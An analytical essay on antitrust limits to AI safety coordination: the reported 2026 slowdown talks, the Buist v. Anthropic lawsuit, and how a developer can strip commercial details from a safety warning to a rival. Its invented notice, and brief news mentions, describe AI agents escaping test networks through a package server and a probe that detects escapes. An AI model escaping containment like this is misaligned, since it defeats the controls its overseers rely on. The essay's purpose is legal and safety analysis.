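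It would be safer for A to describe the capability and the test without asking B for anything. A would leave out how long it expects to pause, and B would not reply with its own plans.

Such a notice may achieve little, because B is free to carry on, and if it does, A has lost time and perhaps customers for nothing. Felstead observes that the promises, checks and penalties that would stop B are also what a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. For now, only a law can solve this problem, either by ordering the pause or by exempting it from antitrust law. The Schiff–Banks bill would exempt joint delays if the companies first notified the Justice Department.

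### The talks disclosed in September 2026

In his essay, Amodei proposed that developers coordinate the pace of their progress. He suggested that the government mediate their discussions, or at least issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. No waiver followed in the days after the essay.

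OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

Lehane's remark shows that the three companies were talking, but not that they discussed release dates or how fast to develop their models. They could have compared evaluation methods or access terms for outside testers with little legal risk. Discussing how long each would pause, or which model it would release next, would have been much riskier.

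The talks may have begun in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some of their training. This overlap is weak evidence of a joint plan, because each company had discovered in July that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that was enough reason to pause and check.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that these events amount to an illegal agreement among the companies to improve their products more slowly. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The subscribers want three times their losses, a court order against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial. No court has found that the agreement exists.

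The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the same-day replies from Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance. According to Stan, it describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The subscribers also allege that coordination began months earlier. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

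The subscribers argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in words quoted by CBS News. This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. The subscribers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

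They also use Amodei's call for a waiver against the companies. They argue that asking for one showed the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and that going ahead without one showed intent. If a court accepted this argument, developers would have a reason not to ask publicly whether an exchange was lawful.

The companies can point out that someone can agree with an essay without agreeing to delay a product. Amodei's plan also included placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to do this. Hosting evaluators does not require a developer to delay a release. A 2007 Supreme Court decision also requires a complaint to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is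 not enough.

It may be hard to show that customers lost anything, because Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Sonnet 5.5 six days later. The subscribers could reply that a slowdown would first affect models still in training, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not released in October, though OpenAI's failed tests are enough to explain that. Private notes from the talks would be much better evidence than anything in the complaint, particularly if they included launch dates or the length of a pause.

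CBS News reported that none of the four companies immediately responded to requests for comment. Before the lawsuit, Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption, which is the closest thing to a public answer on the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The subscribers opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the claims, a ruling that does not decide whether there was a pact.

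Four days earlier, several non-profit organisations had sued the same four companies and Meta for the opposite reason. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the organisations want a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. If the court ordered a freeze, the companies would be stopping because the law required it, as under Alaga and Schuett's legal requirement. If they settled by promising each other to stop, they might need a new defence against their subscribers.

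## Separating technical from commercial content in a single exchange

Real warnings rarely deal with one kind of information at a time. A researcher who has just found something alarming tends to write down everything she knows, so the launch date may end up in the same message as the software flaw. Here is an invented notice that developer A's safety team wants to send to developer B on 4 May:

1. Our next model has crossed our danger threshold for cyberattacks, because it can find unknown flaws in well-defended networks and exploit them without human help.
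2. It scored 66 percent on our hacking test, up from 48 percent four weeks ago.
3. The ability appeared about three quarters of the way through a training run on 100,000 chips, which will end on 18 May.
4. Marlow Bank and Tarn Power, which are trying out an early version, report that its agents broke out of their test networks.
5. The agents escaped through the server that supplies them with software packages, the only machine connected to the internet.
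6. We have disconnected that server and trained a probe to recognise the model's internal activity during an escape.
7. The probe adds 2 percent, or four cents per million tokens, to the cost of serving the model.
8. We will launch with the probe on 15 June, and we think nobody should release a model this strong without one.

### Sorting the notice

| Part of the notice | What B's engineers need | What B's sales staff could learn | What A can send |
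|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New ability | What to test for | How strong A's next product is | The ability, without mentioning A's model |
| 2. Score | A way to test their own model | How fast A is improving | The test |
| 3. Training run | When to start testing | When A might launch | Advice to test during training |
| 4. Customers | Nothing | Which two customers may be having doubts about A | Nothing |
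| 5. Escape route | All of it | Nothing | All of it |
| 6. Safeguard | How to build it | Very little | The method, if A is willing to give it away |
| 7. Cost | Whether they can afford it | What A spends on serving its model | Nothing |
| 8. Launch and advice | Nothing | When to launch or change prices | Nothing |

A can send B only the escape route word for word. If A includes the cost, B can divide four cents by 2 percent to learn that A spends $2.00 per million tokens on serving its model. B's engineers have to know whether they can afford a probe, but A can leave the cost out because Anthropic and Google have already published how cheap probes are.

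At the end of the notice, the sender advises B to hold back a product until it meets a condition. If B replies that it agrees, the two companies have started to decide together what B may sell, even though the advice may look like the most responsible part of the notice.

A could send this version instead:

> In tests, agents that can exploit unknown software flaws without human help have escaped from their network through its one remaining internet connection, the server that supplied software packages. Developers can close this route by copying the packages into the test network beforehand and disconnecting the server. Testing for this ability during training as well as before launch is worthwhile, because it can appear before training ends. A probe that reads a model's internal activity can help detect an escape. The attached tasks reproduce the problem in a simulated network, and the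 attached note explains how to train the probe.

B may still guess that the agents were running on A's next model. Before September 2026, B would have been startled to learn that a rival had a model with this ability. Since then, OpenAI has published that GPT-6 Astra has it, so B would learn only that A has caught up. A could also send the notice anonymously through the Frontier Model Forum, though the Forum has only six members and the others might guess who sent it.

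The short version leaves out the warning that another model with this ability will go on sale in six weeks. Businesses that defend their own networks need that warning more than B does. A can give it to a government tester such as AISI, which can help those businesses prepare without telling B the date.

### How harmless items combine

Deleting the launch date from one notice doesn't help if B can work it out from other messages. Suppose three of A's employees each told B something that seemed harmless. A safety researcher reported on 4 May that A's new model had scored above 50 percent on a hacking test for the first time. An engineer discussing a hardware fault mentioned that the training cluster has 100,000 chips. Another employee, who hoped to swap weeks with B, said that A had booked an outside evaluator for the weeks starting 27 April, 1 June and 6 July.

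B can combine each item with something it already knows:

- **The score band.** A's recent models all went on sale within eight weeks of first scoring above 50 percent, so B expects a launch by 29 June.
- **The cluster size.** B knows when the training run began and how large it will be, as in the earlier compute example. With the number of chips, it can work out that training can't end before 12 May. A has never launched a model less than four weeks after training, so B doesn't expect a launch before 9 June.
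- **The bookings.** Evaluators usually get A's models about two weeks before launch. But A also books them to retest old models, so no single booking proves that a launch is coming.

| What B has heard | When B expects the launch |
|---|---|
| Score band | 4 May to 29 June |
| Cluster size | 9 June or later |
| Bookings | About 11 May, 15 June or 20 July, if any of them is for the new model |
| Score band and cluster size | 9 to 29 June |
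| Score band and bookings | About 11 May or 15 June |
| Cluster size and bookings | About 15 June or 20 July |
| All three | About 15 June |

B has forecast the date that A deleted from the notice, although each of the three employees could honestly say they revealed nothing important. The forecast relies on a few past launches and could be wrong, but B can plan a sales campaign around it.

A therefore has to judge each item against what the recipient already knows. Someone at A needs to keep a record of everything the company has told B, including on calls, and check new messages against it. The judgment may differ for another recipient. A company that rents a data centre to A, as SpaceXAI does to Anthropic, already knows a good deal about the cluster, so it would need only the score band and the bookings.

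Public news also changes what a recipient can work out from private information. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a post in which Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He gave no starting date there, so most readers couldn't use this to predict a launch. But if a rival had heard privately that the run was due to begin on 5 January, it could now move its estimate of the start to 16 February or later.

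A can check a draft by asking an employee who doesn't know the launch plans to play the part of B. She reads everything B is likely to know and guesses the launch date, then reads the draft and guesses again. If her estimate narrows from a three-month range to a two-week range, the draft reveals too much.

### By content, by purpose or by use

A rule for safety exchanges can forbid certain subjects, require a safety purpose, or limit how the recipient uses the information. These approaches give quite different results for A's original notice.

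A list of forbidden subjects is the easiest test to apply, because an engineer can check a draft against it in a few minutes. The list in the 2015 cybersecurity Act would block the probe's cost, probably the launch date, and perhaps the two customers' names. It would wrongly allow the 18-point rise in the score, and perhaps the number of chips, since neither is obviously a price, a customer list or a plan. It might also wrongly block a bare statement that the probe adds 2 percent to costs, even though it could persuade B to install one. The Schiff–Banks bill lists only prices and costs, so it would not block the customers' names or the launch date.

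The whole notice might pass a purpose test. The researcher had no interest in prices and included the launch date so that B would know how long it had to prepare, but B's sales staff could still use the date.

The test can also block a useful warning if the sender has mixed motives. Suppose A's managers approved the notice partly because they hoped B would install a probe too and lose a small cost advantage. B still needs to know about the escape route. The Schiff–Banks bill allows an insubstantial part of an exchange to serve other purposes, but A might have to argue in court about how much its managers' hopes mattered.

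American courts have already rejected a good purpose as a general excuse. Makers of gypsum wallboard phoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers, and said they did so to comply with a law against price discrimination. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to exempt such calls from antitrust law. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the Court's warning in that case that businesses might avoid useful cooperation if they feared punishment for an honest mistake, but that warning concerns criminal penalties. In a civil case, the Court said, a harmful effect on competition can be enough for liability even if nobody intended it.

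A use test would let A send the complete notice if B's security team kept it from the people who set prices and launch dates. This fails if B's head of safety also sits on the committee that decides when to launch, because she can't forget what A plans to do on 15 June. The test would also keep technical information from people who need it, such as B's product engineers, who have to install the probe, and its finance staff, who have to approve the expense.

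Limits on use work better for software than for people, because an inspector can check which data a program uses but not what a committee member remembers. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program recommended rents to landlords using data from their competitors. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the proposed settlement allows recommendations based on a property owner's own data or on public data, but not on competitors' private data. The Department is not relying on limits on use alone, however. Legal 500 reports that a settlement it proposed with Pinnacle, a property manager, in September 2026 would ban Pinnacle both from sharing such information with competitors and from using software that relies on it.

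The safest way to handle A's notice is to begin with content and delete everything B doesn't need. B can then share the escape route widely and limit the rest, including A's identity as the source, to its security staff. A's purpose still matters as evidence if someone sues. The Schiff–Banks bill also combines all three approaches, but its list of subjects is so short that most of the protection for competition would come from its rules on purpose and use.

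None of the three approaches reliably stops B from combining the score band, the cluster size and the bookings. A list might permit each item, all three employees had innocent reasons for sharing them, and B's security staff may not notice that together the items reveal a date. A could catch the problem in advance only by checking a record of what it has already sent.

### Whether the present law is enough

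Several current and former officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous or unvetted products, according to Mondaq. Jonathan Kanter thinks that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already permits legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department also suggested that the existing framework leaves room for such work.

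In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, more bluntly told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop pretending that they needed permission. He also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If he meant an agreement between the two companies, he was recommending the option that carries the most legal risk.

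These officials were mostly responding to Amodei's call for a slowdown and an antitrust waiver, and they did not say how much of a notice like A's a developer may send. Mondaq comes closer to answering that question. It compares reports of incidents, weaknesses and misuse to ordinary cybersecurity warnings, and treats discussions of capabilities, training investment and release timing as legally riskier. A's notice contains both kinds of information.

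The companies disagree about what they need. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Anthropic, as quoted by ICLE, has said that more clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". No frontier developer had asked to meet Woodward by mid-September, but by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

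Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They don't oppose safety talks themselves, and they propose a way to structure them. Lehane's remark gives their accusation some support, because OpenAI was talking to its rivals without an exemption. But about three months before Amodei asked for a waiver, Chris Meserole told Congress that antitrust concerns were holding back the Frontier Model Forum's members. The legal worry therefore seems real, even if companies also find it useful.

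Smaller competitors have their own reasons to object. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies must not write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

Supporters of legislation reply that officials' reassurances leave too much risk because they don't bind private plaintiffs or the states. According to Just Security, the procedures for getting an official opinion on a planned collaboration also often take months. In the example, A gives notice only six weeks before its launch, so an answer might well arrive too late. Federal reassurance is also limited. Asked in April 2026 about developers' cooperation against Chinese copying, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division,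 said it was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

A could reduce the delay by asking the Justice Department to approve a standard form for such notices before it needs one. The form would have spaces for the weakness, the test and the fix, but none for scores, customers, costs or dates. In 2000, the electricity industry's research body got approval for a programme of exchanges rather than for each message. A standard form would suit routine warnings, but would help less with dangers that nobody foresaw when designing it.

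Just Security concedes that the 2015 cybersecurity Act may not have significantly changed what antitrust law permitted. It says the main gain was certainty, which the agencies' 2014 statement had not fully provided. ICLE adds that uncertainty does harm mostly by leading companies to narrow, delay or abandon collaborations. This is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no public record of the warnings companies didn't send.

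In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should get special protection. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but guidance would help. Some experts recommended business review letters from the Justice Department. One of these experts wanted the letters issued promptly, but warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one expert on the panel was open to an exemption.

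The Chamber published the answers without names or exact numbers, so they are a rough guide to expert opinion. The answers also concern agreements to slow down, which are much harder to defend than a technical warning. Experts who see no need for an exemption for those agreements would presumably see even less need for one to cover A's shortened notice.

The same difference explains why two law firms can seem to disagree. Evan Miller of V&E, discussing safety work in general, finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which discusses agreements to slow development, warns that existing laws protect companies only partially.

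### Why safety is a weak defence for an agreement

One of the Chamber's experts objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Court ruled against the society, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. The ban was part of the society's code of ethics and required clients to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee.

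The Court held that under the rule of reason, courts judge whether a restriction promotes or suppresses competition, and that a company may not defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It did not decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. It said that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and that only Congress could make that choice.

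The ruling left each engineer free to refuse to bid. Quinn (1980) explained to fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that the society could not stop its members from bidding. Likewise, A can delay its own model for as long as it likes, but it can't use safety to excuse an agreement that B will do the same.

The case matters less for an exchange of information because A may never need to justify the exchange. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the conduct harmed competition. If the plaintiff does, the company must justify the conduct by showing that it benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful method would have achieved the same benefit. The engineers' ban plainly suppressed competition on price, so the society needed a justification, and the Court did not accept safety as one.

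A's shortened notice should not get that far. It contains almost nothing that B could use to set a price or time a launch, so a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm. In the gypsum case, the Supreme Court accepted that information exchanges between competitors don't always harm competition and can sometimes increase it. If A did need a justification, it could say that its warning helped B make a better product, which benefits competition as well as safety.

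The original notice would be much harder to defend. Suppose B had been planning a May discount to win customers before A could launch. After reading that A won't launch until 15 June, B keeps its old price for another month. B's subscribers could point to that as a specific harm. If A replied that it was only trying to warn B, they could show the court the shortened version and ask why A hadn't sent that instead.

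If B promises to follow A's advice that nobody should release such a strong model without a probe, the two companies have an agreement about what each may sell. To defend it, they would have to argue, much as the engineers did, that customers are safer with less choice. B can avoid this by making no promise, running the attached tasks on its own model, and deciding for itself whether that model is ready.
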